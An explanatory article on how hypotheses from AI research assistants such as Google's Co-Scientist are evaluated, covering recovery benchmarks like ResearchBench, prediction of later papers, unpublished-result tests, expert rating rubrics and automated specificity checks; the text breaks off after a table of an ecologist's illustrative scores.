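# Evaluating the scientific hypotheses that AI research assistants propose: expert ratings, literature grounding and study design

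## What is judged when an AI research assistant proposes a hypothesis?

An AI research assistant is a system built on a language model that searches the scientific literature and proposes hypotheses for a researcher's question. Google, the research organisation FutureHouse and others have presented such systems since 2024. These systems can propose far more hypotheses than a laboratory has the time or money to test, so someone has to decide which ones to test. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field's methods, evaluators assess research ideas before the proposed experiments have produced any results. They judge how promising a hypothesis looks and learn later, if at all, whether it was right.

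A hypothesis is a claim about the world that has not yet been established and that some observation or experiment could count against. For example, Google's system proposed that the drug KIRA6 slows the growth of acute myeloid leukaemia cells. An experiment could count against this, because treated cells may grow just as fast as untreated ones. "Protein handling matters in leukaemia" barely qualifies as a hypothesis, since almost any result would fit it. The rating instructions in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) similarly require a feasible hypothesis to relate variables that researchers can define, measure and test.

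A research idea is broader than a hypothesis because it proposes a whole project, usually a hypothesis or a method with a plan for testing it. Many studies ask experts to rate whole research ideas, so an expert may give a low rating because they object to the experiment, not the hypothesis.

Names for the systems vary too. The labels in *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, include *AI scientists*, *co-scientists* and *hypothesis machines*. The paper reserves "assistant" for less autonomous tools and classes Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin as "agents". Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the same two systems, has "AI research assistants" in its title. Assistants and agents differ in autonomy, but the problem of judgement is much the same for both, so long as the system gives a scientist a hypothesis and the scientist has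 to decide what to do with it.

### How Co-Scientist gets from a question to a hypothesis

Co-Scientist is a convenient example because its developers have published its instructions and samples of its intermediate output. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) announced it in February 2025 in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) give the full account in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which Nature published in May 2026. The version they describe ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models, which newer models have since overtaken. Google has since extended the system. Le Fil IA (2026) reported in *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* that by August 2026 it could plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write papers. The description below covers the earlier, hypothesis-generating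 version that Gottweis and colleagues evaluated.

The scientist begins by writing a research goal in ordinary language. It can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of earlier papers attached. One of the published examples asks for a new hypothesis about the cause of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control movement die. The goal specifies that the cause should involve a chemical change to the proteins of the nuclear pore, the channel through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus, and it asks for a feasible experiment. Co-Scientist converts this into a short configuration that lists what the scientist prefers, the qualities to look for (here novelty and feasibility) and the constraints. The same criteria later govern the system's internal reviews, so the scientist's wording at this first step already shapes what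 will count as a good answer. (Gottweis and colleagues warn that the ALS example is an illustration, may contain errors and is no guide to treatment.)

A set of agents then starts running. Each agent is the language model under a particular set of instructions, with access to tools such as web search. A supervising program controls which agent runs next and how much computation each one gets.

The Generation agent searches the web for relevant papers, summarises them and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by writing out a debate among imaginary experts. Its hypothesis for ALS was roughly that stress on the cell adds chemical tags to two pore proteins, Nup98 and Nup62. In this hypothesis, the tagged proteins then hold on to TDP-43, a protein known to collect in the wrong part of the cell in most ALS cases, and the trapped TDP-43 disrupts traffic in and out of the nucleus. The hypothesis was part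 of a larger research idea, which included a plan to grow motor neurons from the stem cells of patients and healthy people, stress them with a series of drugs and heat shocks, and measure the tags on the two pore proteins.

Next the Reflection agent reviews each draft. It first does a quick check without web search to discard drafts with obvious flaws, then searches the literature for a fuller review. In the ALS case, the review listed the misplaced TDP-43 and the disrupted nuclear traffic as well documented, and the tagging of the pore proteins as new. It also raised objections that a human specialist might raise, about why this mechanism should harm motor neurons in particular and whether the trapping comes before or after the other signs of disease. A further check examines each of the hypothesis's assumptions separately, because a single false one can undermine a hypothesis that seems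 plausible overall.

The novelty ratings given by Co-Scientist's Reflection agent depend heavily on its literature search. Gottweis and colleagues had the agent rate 200 ideas from published papers, which therefore deserved low novelty scores. The average score was 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. Without search, a language model is evidently a poor judge of whether an idea is new. Even with search, Co-Scientist can miss earlier work behind a paywall because it relies on open-access literature.

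The surviving hypotheses enter a tournament. The Ranking agent compares them two at a time and updates their scores after each result, as in chess ratings. In the published ALS match, the rival hypothesis treated a cellular stress response as the trigger of the disease, whereas most researchers regard it as a reaction. The simulated panel called the rival bolder but chose the nuclear pore hypothesis because it was more focused and a laboratory could start testing it with standard methods. That choice is defensible, but the ranking depends on how the judge weighs boldness against testability, and a scientist who prefers bolder ideas might have chosen the rival.

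Three other agents use the results. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses to help remove duplicates. The Evolution agent writes new versions of the leading hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps from the literature. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot displace a good hypothesis. The Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. For ALS, a very common criticism was that the proposed mechanism could not be shown to be an initial cause of the disease rather than a consequence. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), an account for general readers, describes the cycle as generating, debating and evolving ideas, and states that most of the computation goes into verification.

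The scientist can change the goal, write reviews or enter their own hypotheses into the tournament at any stage. At the end they receive a ranked list and an overview of possible research directions, and they choose what to test. In the leukaemia project, oncologists reviewed thirty top-ranked drug candidates and picked five to test in the laboratory, so the experiments tested the oncologists' selection as well as the software's output.

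### Better hypotheses or better research

A study of an AI research assistant can measure the quality of its hypotheses, meaning whether they are new, plausible, testable and worth testing. It can also measure how much the assistant improves a researcher's work, for instance by helping them reach better hypotheses, or reach them sooner, than they would alone.

A hypothesis can be good without helping the researcher, and a mediocre one can still help. An assistant might propose an excellent hypothesis that the researcher had already thought of, so the researcher gains nothing. Or it might propose five mediocre ones, one of which reminds the researcher of an old puzzling result and leads to a good idea. Expert ratings of the assistant's output would not measure that benefit.

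Measuring the quality of an assistant's hypotheses and measuring how much it improves researchers' work also require different studies. A study of quality needs a set of hypotheses and people competent to judge them. A study of improvement needs to compare what researchers achieve with and without the assistant on comparable questions. This second kind is harder to run, and it is easy to mistake weaker evidence for it. Gottweis and colleagues report that the leukaemia project took an expert clinician less than an hour to set up and about three hours for the final selection, and that scientists who used the system thought it did work that would otherwise take days or weeks. The hours are useful to know, but the time saved is the users' estimate, made without a comparison group.

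User satisfaction is another stand-in for the quality of a hypothesis. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* covers a study in which 22 researchers gave a tool higher ratings for supporting their creativity, and classes this as a measure of tool experience, separate from expert judgements of novelty. People may enjoy a tool that doesn't improve their hypotheses. Such ratings still matter, since nobody benefits from an assistant they refuse to use, but they measure something narrower than either of the other two.

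Evidence about the hypotheses themselves comes in four main kinds, and the Co-Scientist study contains all of them.

- *Expert ratings* are judgements by people with research experience in the field, given as scores or as a ranking. Biomedical researchers rated Co-Scientist's answers to questions that they had written themselves.
- *Automated scores* come from software, usually a language model that grades hypotheses or compares them, as in Co-Scientist's internal tournament.
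- *Recovery of known findings* tests whether a system can arrive at a result that scientists already have but the system has not seen. Gottweis and colleagues drew 200 such findings from biology papers that appeared after the model's training data ended, and filtered the search results to keep the answers out.
- *Experimental test* means carrying out the proposed experiment, as the team did when it tried some of the suggested drugs on leukaemia cells.

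An experiment is the most direct way to judge a hypothesis, but also the rarest. Gottweis and colleagues call large-scale experimental validation infeasible because of the time and resources it takes. Most published comparisons between assistants therefore rely on ratings or automated scores.

### The vocabulary of a rating study

The experts in the Co-Scientist study scored novelty and impact from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One expert's 3 may be another's 4, so a careful study supplies a written rubric that defines what the scale measures and, ideally, what each point on it means. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) defines a 1 for novelty as a hypothesis that someone has already published in essentially the same form, a 3 as one that overlaps significantly with earlier themes, and a 5 as one that makes a substantial new contribution. Experts who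 disagree about a 3 can then use the definition to discuss how much the hypothesis overlaps with earlier work.

The baseline is what the assistant has to beat, so it determines what a win means. Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist with two Gemini 2.0 models and with OpenAI's o1. Since Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0, comparing it with those models helps show whether the agents, the searching and the tournament add anything to the underlying model. That comparison can't show whether the system beats a good scientist, which would require a baseline of hypotheses written by scientists. The natural baseline for judging improvement is a researcher working with their usual tools.

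In a blind rating, the judge does not know which system or person produced the hypothesis, so that opinions about AI, or about Google, don't affect the scores. The experts in the Co-Scientist study rated blind, and so did the six in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), who each received five proposals with the identity of the generating system removed. Removing names may not be enough, because writing style can reveal the author. In a 2024 comparison of human and AI research ideas, Si and colleagues also put the proposals into a common style before the experts saw them. A study of whether an assistant improves researchers' hypotheses cannot be fully blind, because the researchers know whether they are using it, but the people who judge the hypotheses can still be kept from knowing.

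Finally, a study can use a paired (within-subject) design, in which each expert rates or uses every system, or a between-group design, in which each system gets different experts. Suppose that a generous expert, Ana, would give system X a 4 and system Y a 3, while a strict one, Ben, would give X a 2 and Y a 1. If both rate both systems, each finds X better by one point, and Ben's strictness doesn't affect the comparison. If Ana rates only X and Ben only Y, X appears to lead by three points. If they swap systems, Y appears to lead by one. With a hundred experts randomly assigned to each group, such differences would largely average out, but studies of research assistants seldom have a hundred experts in any one specialty, so pairing is more practical. In the Co-Scientist evaluation, which was paired, each expert ranked the answers of all four systems to the same question.

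Pairing works less well when experts use the assistants instead of rating their output, because a researcher who has worked on a question with one system will remember what it proposed when trying the next. Studies usually address this by giving each person a different question for each system and varying the order of the systems. Using different questions adds some noise, because one may be easier than another.

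## Why is there no fixed answer key for new hypotheses?

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers, which a program scores in the same way for every system. It suits questions whose answers somebody already knows, so it is a bad fit for hypotheses that are supposed to be new. Developers use static benchmarks to test most other abilities of language models. Anyone can repeat such a test, and a developer can compare a new model with an old one in an afternoon, whereas expert ratings are slow and expensive. Gottweis and colleagues call for more objective and automated ways to evaluate hypotheses than the rankings they used.

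### What goes wrong with stored answers

The most basic problem is that a new hypothesis has no known answer to store. If benchmark designers knew whether cell stress adds tags to the pore proteins in ALS, the claim would no longer be a hypothesis. They can only store answers to old questions and hope that a system that does well on those will also do well on new ones.

A model that does well on questions with known answers can still do badly on questions without them. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) describes a model that predicted what enzymes do. It scored well on enzymes with known functions that its developers had held back for testing, although some of those answers may have leaked into its training. For enzymes whose function nobody knew, it made hundreds of predictions that were almost certainly wrong. One was that a gene in the bacterium *E.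 coli* is responsible for making mycothiol, a substance the bacterium does not make.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a proof written in the formal language Lean even if nobody has proved the result before. The check settles whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to decide whether it was worth proving.

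Outside mathematics, a question usually has several good answers. A disease can have more than one cause, so two different hypotheses about it may both be worth testing and both be true. A benchmark whose answer key lists only one of them gives no credit for the other. Its designers would have to think of every good answer in advance to include them all.

Using answers from published papers creates a risk of contamination, meaning that the model may already have been trained on the answer or may be able to look it up. A language model learns from text collected up to a cutoff date. If that text included the paper, the model may repeat the paper's hypothesis from memory, and the output will look the same as if the model had worked the idea out. A system with web search can also find the paper online, which is why Gottweis and colleagues filtered Co-Scientist's search results. Choosing papers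 published after the cutoff helps, but a finding that a journal publishes in September may have been online as a preprint since January.

Finally, a hypothesis stops being new once someone else publishes it. Suppose experts agree in January that a hypothesis is new, and a benchmark stores that verdict. If a laboratory publishes the same idea in March, a system that proposes it in April will still get full marks for novelty. In a review of its KIRA6 hypothesis, Co-Scientist rated the novelty as moderate because other researchers had already explored the drug's target, a protein called IRE1α, in this kind of leukaemia, but not with this drug. A single new paper on KIRA6 could have made that rating wrong.

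Researchers have tried to get around these problems by comparing hypotheses with work that scientists did independently of the system. This can be a recent paper, the literature of the following years, or an unpublished laboratory result.

### Recovering the hypothesis of a recent paper

A recovery benchmark gives a system the background of a published paper, hides the paper's hypothesis, and measures how close the system gets to it. Liu, Yang and colleagues released a large one, *ResearchBench*, in March 2025. The final version (2026) covers 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 or later in leading journals.

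The benchmark rests on a theory of where hypotheses come from. Liu and colleagues assume that most hypotheses combine a research background with one or more inspirations, meaning pieces of knowledge from elsewhere. In their notation,

$$h = f(b, i_1, \dots, i_k)$$

where *h* is the hypothesis, *b* the background and each *i* an inspiration. Their example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The background was the problem of adjusting a model with many layers to fit data, and the inspiration was the chain rule from calculus.

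A language model reads each paper and extracts the research question, a survey of earlier methods, the inspirations (each represented by a cited paper) and the hypothesis. Five doctoral students checked 62 of these extractions and found major errors in five, so roughly one in twelve reference answers may contain a major error.

The benchmark then has three tasks. In retrieval, the system is given the titles and abstracts of 75 papers, two or three of which are the real inspirations, and picks three. GPT-4o did best of the twelve models and found 46% of the real inspirations, compared with the 4% that random picking would find. In composition, the system receives the background and the real inspirations and writes a hypothesis. In ranking, it compares the published hypothesis with 15 alternatives, one pair at a time.

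Composition is the closest of these to what a research assistant does. Another language model scores each attempt from 0 to 5 by counting how many key points it shares with the published hypothesis, which usually has three at most:

| Score | What the proposed hypothesis contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | All the key points, used in nearly the same way, with no useless additions |
| 4 | All the key points, plus useless or harmful additions |
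| 3 | Two key points, with others missing |
| 2 | One key point, with others missing |
| 1 | At least one key point, but used differently |
| 0 | No key point in common |

The models averaged about 2.1 to 2.9 points, or 43% to 57% of the maximum. That is typically one or two of the three key points, even though Liu and colleagues had given them the papers that inspired the real hypothesis. The models were from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

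A hypothesis that scores 0 against a published paper may still be correct. Suppose researchers ask why so many honeybee colonies in one valley die each winter, and publish the hypothesis that an autumn fungicide kills gut bacteria that the bees need to digest their winter stores. The key points are the fungicide, the gut bacteria and the digestion of the stores. An assistant given only the question and the background proposes that warm Octobers keep the queen laying too long, so the workers exhaust themselves feeding larvae and start the winter too weak to survive. This is specific, and a beekeeper could test it next autumn by keeping half the hives cool, but it scores 0 because it shares no key point with the paper. It would still score 0 if the test supported it and warm Octobers turned out to kill more colonies than the fungicide. An assistant that proposed the fungicide explanation would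 score 5 even if the fungicide later turned out to be harmless.

The ranking task has the same weakness. The model must choose which of two hypotheses would be more effective in a real experiment, and the published one always counts as the right choice, even though nobody tested the 15 alternatives. Liu and colleagues examined 100 ranking errors and attributed most of them to the order in which the two hypotheses appeared. In 11 cases, however, both hypotheses were reasonable, but the model's choice still counted as a mistake.

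Liu and colleagues call their three tasks "sufficient", meaning that a system that did all three perfectly would do discovery as a whole perfectly. The 2025 version used the weaker term "near-sufficient". "Sufficient" seems right for rediscovering what scientists have published, but a system that regularly had better ideas than the published ones would lose points on this benchmark.

Fairly good evidence suggests that contamination contributed little to the scores. Liu and colleagues reran the tasks using only papers published after July 2024. If memory had inflated the original scores, they should drop on the newer papers. The comparison is uninformative for GPT-4o, because its training data ended in October 2023, before any paper in the benchmark came out. It is useful for models with a cutoff partway through 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (June). Their retrieval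 scores rose by about one percentage point, and Gemini's composition score fell by 0.3.

A model from late 2026 has very likely read those 2024 papers, so they are now a poor test. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to renew the benchmark. Software does the extraction, so they can build a new edition from newer papers whenever the cutoff dates move forward. This helps with contamination and expiring novelty, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. If an old model scored 55% on the 2024 papers and a new one scores 60% on the 2026 papers, the newer papers may just be easier, and someone has to run the old model on them to find out. Renewal also doesn't solve the problem with the bee hypothesis, which would score 0 in any edition that contained the fungicide paper.

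### Predicting later papers

The bee hypothesis would have a better chance of a match if any later paper could count as one. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* on 50 topics in machine learning, a field that publishes quickly enough to make such a test practical.

For each topic, the system first read up to 48 papers from 2019 to 2024 and wrote organised notes on them. It then covered 2024 and 2025 in six two-month steps. At each step it read the new papers, updated its notes and proposed about three hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as a hit if it closely matched a paper from the validation period, which began in 2025. A language model scored the match based on the paper's opening, and a hit needed at least 6 out of 10.

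About 5.8% of the system's hypotheses were hits, compared with 3.0% for a baseline that put all the papers into a single prompt. The system had at least one hit on 36 of the 50 topics, and the baseline on 15. Because the field is so crowded, some hypotheses will match a later paper by luck, so the gap between the two systems is more informative than either hit rate. On average, the hits came 404 days before the matching paper appeared. In November 2024, for example, the system proposed combining several recent techniques to stabilise the training of language models on human preferences, and a paper with a similar combination appeared in February 2026.

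This design needs no stored answer when the system makes its proposals, and it can credit several different hypotheses on the same question. Its weakness is that a hit shows only that other researchers pursued the idea, and they may have failed. It may also take years for anyone to pursue a good idea.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their own results illustrates it. They tried a more elaborate version of the system, which labelled each change in the literature before proposing hypotheses. A language model rated its hypotheses as more original (5.6 out of 10, against 4.2), but only 1.4% of them were hits. Tao and colleagues suggest that such hypotheses may be ahead of the field. They may be right, but hypotheses that the field is right to ignore would also score poorly on this test.

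The same version did better when several recent papers had reached similar conclusions (3.8% hits) than when new findings contradicted old ones (0.8%). The difference is shaky because there were only 12 hits in total, but it is expected, since the next step is easy to guess when papers agree. Fields often most need new hypotheses where findings contradict each other, yet a developer who tuned an assistant to raise its hit rate might well steer it away from contradictions and towards work that other people were about to do anyway.

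Contamination is also hard to rule out. The prompts contained only papers from before each set of proposals, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that wrote the hypotheses, could also draw on its training data. Tao and colleagues give its training cutoff both as 2024 or earlier and as some time before the second quarter of 2025. Three of the four hits they describe in detail match papers from January or February 2025, which the model could have seen if the later date is right. The fourth matches a paper from February 2026, after either cutoff. Any leak would presumably have helped the baseline too, so it casts less doubt on the advantage over the baseline than on the 5.8%.

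### Matching an unpublished result

The best protection against contamination is to test a system on a question whose answer is unpublished. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025), Gottweis, Penades and colleagues note that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate. They therefore gave Co-Scientist a question that their laboratories had taken years to answer, and did so before the answer was published. A pending patent had delayed publication, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025).

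The question was how cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), stretches of DNA that some bacteria carry, spread from one species to another. They occur in many species of bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, typically has a protein shell that holds its DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium. cf-PICIs can build their own shells but not tails. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) had found that the shells take tails from phages of unrelated species. Imperial College London's *Broad range infective particles for DNA delivery across bacterial species* explains that the borrowed tail determines which bacteria the hybrid can enter.

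Co-Scientist received the question with some background material and could search the web. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages and so reach a wider range of hosts, which is what the laboratories had found. José Penadés, who co-led the work, at first suspected that someone had broken into his computer, and wrote to Google to check. According to Google DeepMind, the company confirmed that the system had not seen his results.

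The match is less remarkable than it sounds, because the same team had published a paper in 2023 reporting that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread, and Co-Scientist had that paper among its background material. At the time, the team thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It later discovered that they can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. A participant in the online discussion *Sparks of original thought* concludes that the system was interpolating from what it had been given. Google DeepMind's account leaves out the 2023 paper, which makes the system's advance look larger than it was.

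Penadés accepts much of the criticism. In *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, he says, "Everything was already published, but in different bits," and that the system put the bits together. He adds that his team tried other AI systems and none found the answer; some failed even when they had the paper describing it. Penadés has received no funding from Google, but he co-authored the papers on Co-Scientist and so has a stake in how they are received.

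The critics are right that the step was short. If they mean that Co-Scientist looked the answer up, they are probably wrong, because the complete hypothesis was not in print. Combining published pieces doesn't disqualify a hypothesis either, since on Liu and colleagues' theory most human hypotheses arise the same way. Co-Scientist may even have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limit to phages in the same cell, which had held the researchers back. Penadés's point about the other systems is weaker than it seems, because a system that misses an answer in its input is failing at reading. Doing better than that system is little evidence of skill in forming hypotheses.

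Penadés said that Co-Scientist's other four hypotheses all made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. If hypotheses are scored by whether they match the hidden answer, all four are misses. The one the group took up may have been the most useful part of the output, because the researchers already knew the top-ranked answer.

A single question also can't give a success rate, and a failed attempt might have attracted no attention. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the Google study was "more of a showcase paper" and that other scientists could not readily repeat it without working with Google. To estimate the success rate properly, dozens of laboratories would need to set aside unpublished results, put the questions to the system and report both matches and misses. They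 would also have to keep finding new results, because each one works as a test only until it is published. The paper by He and colleagues came out in *Cell* in 2025, so the training data for later models may include the explanation of where cf-PICIs get their tails.

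## What do expert rating scales ask?

When there is no answer key or finished experiment to check a hypothesis against, researchers usually ask experts in the field to score it. The meaning of a 4 out of 5 depends on the question the experts answered, and studies word their questions very differently, sometimes even for scales with the same name.

### The qualities that experts score

Most rating forms cover some of these six qualities:

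- *Novelty*: how far the hypothesis departs from what researchers have already published or proposed.
- *Specificity*: how exactly it names its variables, mechanism, conditions and predicted result. Some forms have "clarity" instead, but a sentence can be clear and still say very little.
- *Feasibility*: whether researchers could test it with realistic time, money and methods.
- *Probability*: how likely the expert thinks it is to be true, before anyone has tested it. Several studies call this validity or validness.
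- *Impact*: how much would change if it were true. "Significance" and "interestingness" are close relatives.
- *Literature grounding*: whether real, correctly cited work supports the claims behind it. Experts seldom score this separately, and checking it means going through the citations.

One of the longest forms, from *Development, validation, and usage of metrics to evaluate the quality of clinical research hypotheses* (2025), has a full version with ten dimensions and 39 items, and a brief version with 12 items on validity, significance and feasibility. An expert rating 20 hypotheses would give 780 answers on the full version and 240 on the brief one. But the brief version has no novelty scale, so an AI assistant that only repeated sound, important hypotheses from the literature could do well on it.

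Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery*, used just three scales but defined every point on them. Their system ran on GPT-3.5 and is now history, but the rubric is still one of the clearest. Three doctoral students in marketing used it on 400 social-science hypotheses, although only one of them rated the full set. In shortened form, it reads:

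| Points | Validness | Novelty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely reflects reality | Completely novel; no existing literature proposes it | Ready to publish without changes |
| 4 | One or two minor conflicts with reality, easy to fix | The main argument or several sub-arguments are novel | Ready after minor changes |
| 3 | A moderate conflict, or several minor ones | Only one or two sub-arguments seem novel | Needs major changes or rebuilding |
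| 2 | A major conflict, or true only in rare circumstances that it does not mention | Not novel, but combines topics in an inspiring way | Not worth modifying, but a small part is inspiring |
| 1 | Completely contradicts reality | Neither novel nor inspiring | Neither helpful nor inspiring |

No expert can know whether an untested hypothesis completely reflects reality, so a validness score is an estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* more realistically has raters judge how believable a hypothesis sounds. But the instructions add that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive", which counts against surprising hypotheses that happen to be true. Business doctoral students told Yang and colleagues that top journals like counterintuitive hypotheses best, and such hypotheses tend to get lower validness scores. One example,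 that people in collectivist cultures buy more things to show off than people in individualist ones, scored 3.3 for validness and 4.0 for both novelty and helpfulness.

Helpfulness is closer to an overall rating than to a separate quality. A hypothesis must be novel, valid, clear and specific to earn a 5 for helpfulness, so adding the novelty, validness and helpfulness scores together counts novelty and validness twice.

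Other recent rubrics differ in length and wording. In *DN-Hypo-Pipeline*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) had experts and language models rate computer science ideas. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) asked professors about hypotheses from an AI system. *The Roles of a Secondary Data Analytics Tool and Experience*, the protocol for a study of clinical researchers, has raters agree or disagree with several statements about each quality.

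| Quality | Study | Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Yang and colleagues ("validness") | 1–5, every point defined | 5 means that it completely reflects reality |
| Probability | *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* | 1–9 | How believable it sounds, given existing knowledge or its own logic |
| Grounding and feasibility | Lin and colleagues ("validness") | 1–5, every point defined | 5 means strong support from theory or evidence, and a clearly feasible test |
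| Novelty | Yang and colleagues | 1–5, every point defined | 5 means that no existing literature proposes it |
| Novelty | Lin and colleagues | 1–5, every point defined | 5 means a fundamentally new problem, method or perspective |
| Novelty | Sengupta and colleagues | Four levels | Not, weakly, moderately or strongly novel relative to the literature |
| Specificity | Sengupta and colleagues ("quality") | 1–5, only the ends labelled | Clarity, specificity and testability together, from very poor to excellent |
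| Specificity | *The Roles of a Secondary Data Analytics Tool and Experience* ("clarity") | 1–5, disagree to agree | Clarity about the purpose, groups, variables and their relationships |
| Feasibility | *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* | 0–5 | How realistic it is for a doctoral-level researcher with one or two months |
| Impact | Lin and colleagues ("significance") | 1–5, every point defined | 5 means that it could substantially change a major area of computer science |

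The two validness scales have the same name but little else in common. On the scale that Lin and colleagues used, a 2 can mean that a hypothesis has weak support or that it is hard to evaluate, and the score doesn't show which. Their novelty scale measures how much a hypothesis differs from known ideas, whereas Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether anyone had proposed it before. A modest variation on a known idea that nobody has published could reasonably get a 4 from Yang's raters and a 2 from Lin's. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the scales have the same wording.

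A feasibility rating depends on how much time the rater assumes is available. In one or two months, a laboratory test of an existing drug may be realistic, but a ten-year study of diet is not, even if its methods are routine.

Yang and colleagues deliberately left significance out, arguing that even experts struggle to tell which social-science hypothesis matters more and that the standard changes over time. Research on making assembly lines more efficient seemed very significant in the 1960s, but in recent decades research on depression among assembly-line workers has seemed more significant. This is a good reason not to treat an impact score as a forecast. But a laboratory that can run only five experiments still has to decide what matters to it now, and an impact score can record that decision.

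### What makes a hypothesis specific

Suppose an assistant proposes that "street lighting disrupts hidden relationships between plants and insects". This is an invented example, and so is the following sharper version:

> White LED street lamps keep moths circling the light instead of visiting flowers. In July, red clover within 20 metres of a lit lamp will therefore set at least 15% fewer seeds than red clover at the same distance from an unlit lamp.

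The sharper version supplies five things that the vague one lacks:

- *Variables.* The experimenter changes whether the lamp is on and counts the seeds in each flower head. "Hidden relationships" gives nobody anything to count.
- *A mechanism.* The moths stay at the lamp, so they pollinate less clover.
- *Conditions.* The claim concerns red clover, in July, near white LED lamps. A study of orange lamps in October would not settle it.
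- *An expected observation.* The prediction has a direction and a size, at least 15% fewer seeds.
- *A result that would refute it.* If clover near lit and unlit lamps sets about the same number of seeds, the prediction is wrong. The mechanism can also fail separately. Suppose the researchers put nets over some flowers every night, near both kinds of lamp, to keep the moths off. If the netted flowers show the same gap in seeds, the missing moths can't be the cause, and perhaps the light affects the plant directly.

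Sengupta and colleagues found a similar contrast between language models. Weaker models proposed claims such as "emotional language is persuasive". OpenAI's o3 proposed that counterarguments that acknowledge the other person's feelings before turning to logic are more persuasive than those that rely on logic alone. A researcher could sort real arguments into those two groups and compare them.

A long hypothesis can still be vague. One of the highly rated hypotheses in the study by Yang and colleagues has five sentences about female chief marketing officers, their empathy and their view of the drawbacks of corporate social responsibility programmes. It adds emotional intelligence, organisational culture and industry as influences, mostly without predicting their effects. Almost any result would fit a claim that culture "will further influence" a relationship. An expert still gave the hypothesis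 4.5 for validness and 4 for both novelty and helpfulness. A rater who had to write down what result would refute it might have given it lower scores.

### Can software detect specificity?

Some parts of a specific hypothesis leave traces in the text that a program can look for. Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, did this for hypotheses from a system of several cooperating language models. The program checks for four elements, gives each a 1 if present and a 0 if absent, and takes the average:

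$$\text{Specificity} = \tfrac{1}{4}(\text{domain} + \text{mechanism} + \text{measurable variable} + \text{testability})$$

A hypothesis counts as specific if it scores at least 0.75. The program first looks for labelled fields in the system's output. If a field is missing, it searches for typical words, such as "mechanism" or "effect" for a mechanism, "temperature" or "energy" for a measurable variable, and "experiment" or "model" for testability.

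This check is fast and consistent, but it is easy to pass. The domain comes from the problem that the system was working on, so every hypothesis gets that point automatically and needs only two of the other three. Going by those example words, "An experiment will show the effect of energy" would get full marks. The clover hypothesis might lose the point for its mechanism because it describes the mechanism without any of the listed words. Rodríguez Álvarez describes the wider set of checks as measuring structural validity, not scientific validity. The specificity scores were not compared with expert ratings, so nobody knows how often the two would agree.

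A language model can read for meaning, but it too may give a hypothesis a high score just because every required field is filled in. Tao and colleagues had one score falsifiability from 1 to 10, with high scores for hypotheses that named an experiment concretely enough for someone to run it. All three systems they compared averaged between 7.7 and 7.9. They attribute this to their prompt, which required every hypothesis to fill in fields such as the baseline, the expected observation and the evaluation plan. These fields can be filled in with little detail, as in their hypothesis about training language models on human preferences. Its expected observations include smoother reward curves and better test scores, but it doesn't specify how much better. Its "failure mode" is that the combined techniques may be hard to tune, which is a practical difficulty rather than a result that would count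 against the hypothesis.

An expert can tell whether the named mechanism could produce the predicted result, and whether that result would rule out a rival explanation. Sengupta and colleagues asked their professors to rate "quality", but a single number covering clarity, specificity and testability reveals little about that judgement. For example, "Emotional language is persuasive" is clear but not specific, so a professor could defend a 2 or a 4. It would be sensible for software to send back hypotheses with missing parts, and for experts to judge whether the parts make sense.

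### Why a sharper hypothesis can score lower

Imagine that an ecologist rates both versions of the street-lamp hypothesis from 1 to 5. She knows of an earlier study in which another wildflower got fewer moth visits and set fewer seeds near street lamps. Her scores might look like this:

| Quality | Vague | Sharp | Her reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4 | 2 | She can't think of a paper about "hidden relationships", but the sharp version extends a known result to a new plant |
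| Specificity | 1 | 5 | Only the sharp version says what to measure and what to expect |
| Feasibility | 2 | 4 | The vague version suggests no test; the sharp one needs a summer, some nets and a cooperative council |
| Probability | 5 | 3 | Lighting surely disrupts something, but moths may matter too little to clover for a 15% loss |
| Impact | 4 | 3 | The vague version seems to cover all plants and insects |
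| Grounding | 2 | 4 | She can compare each step of the sharp version with earlier studies |

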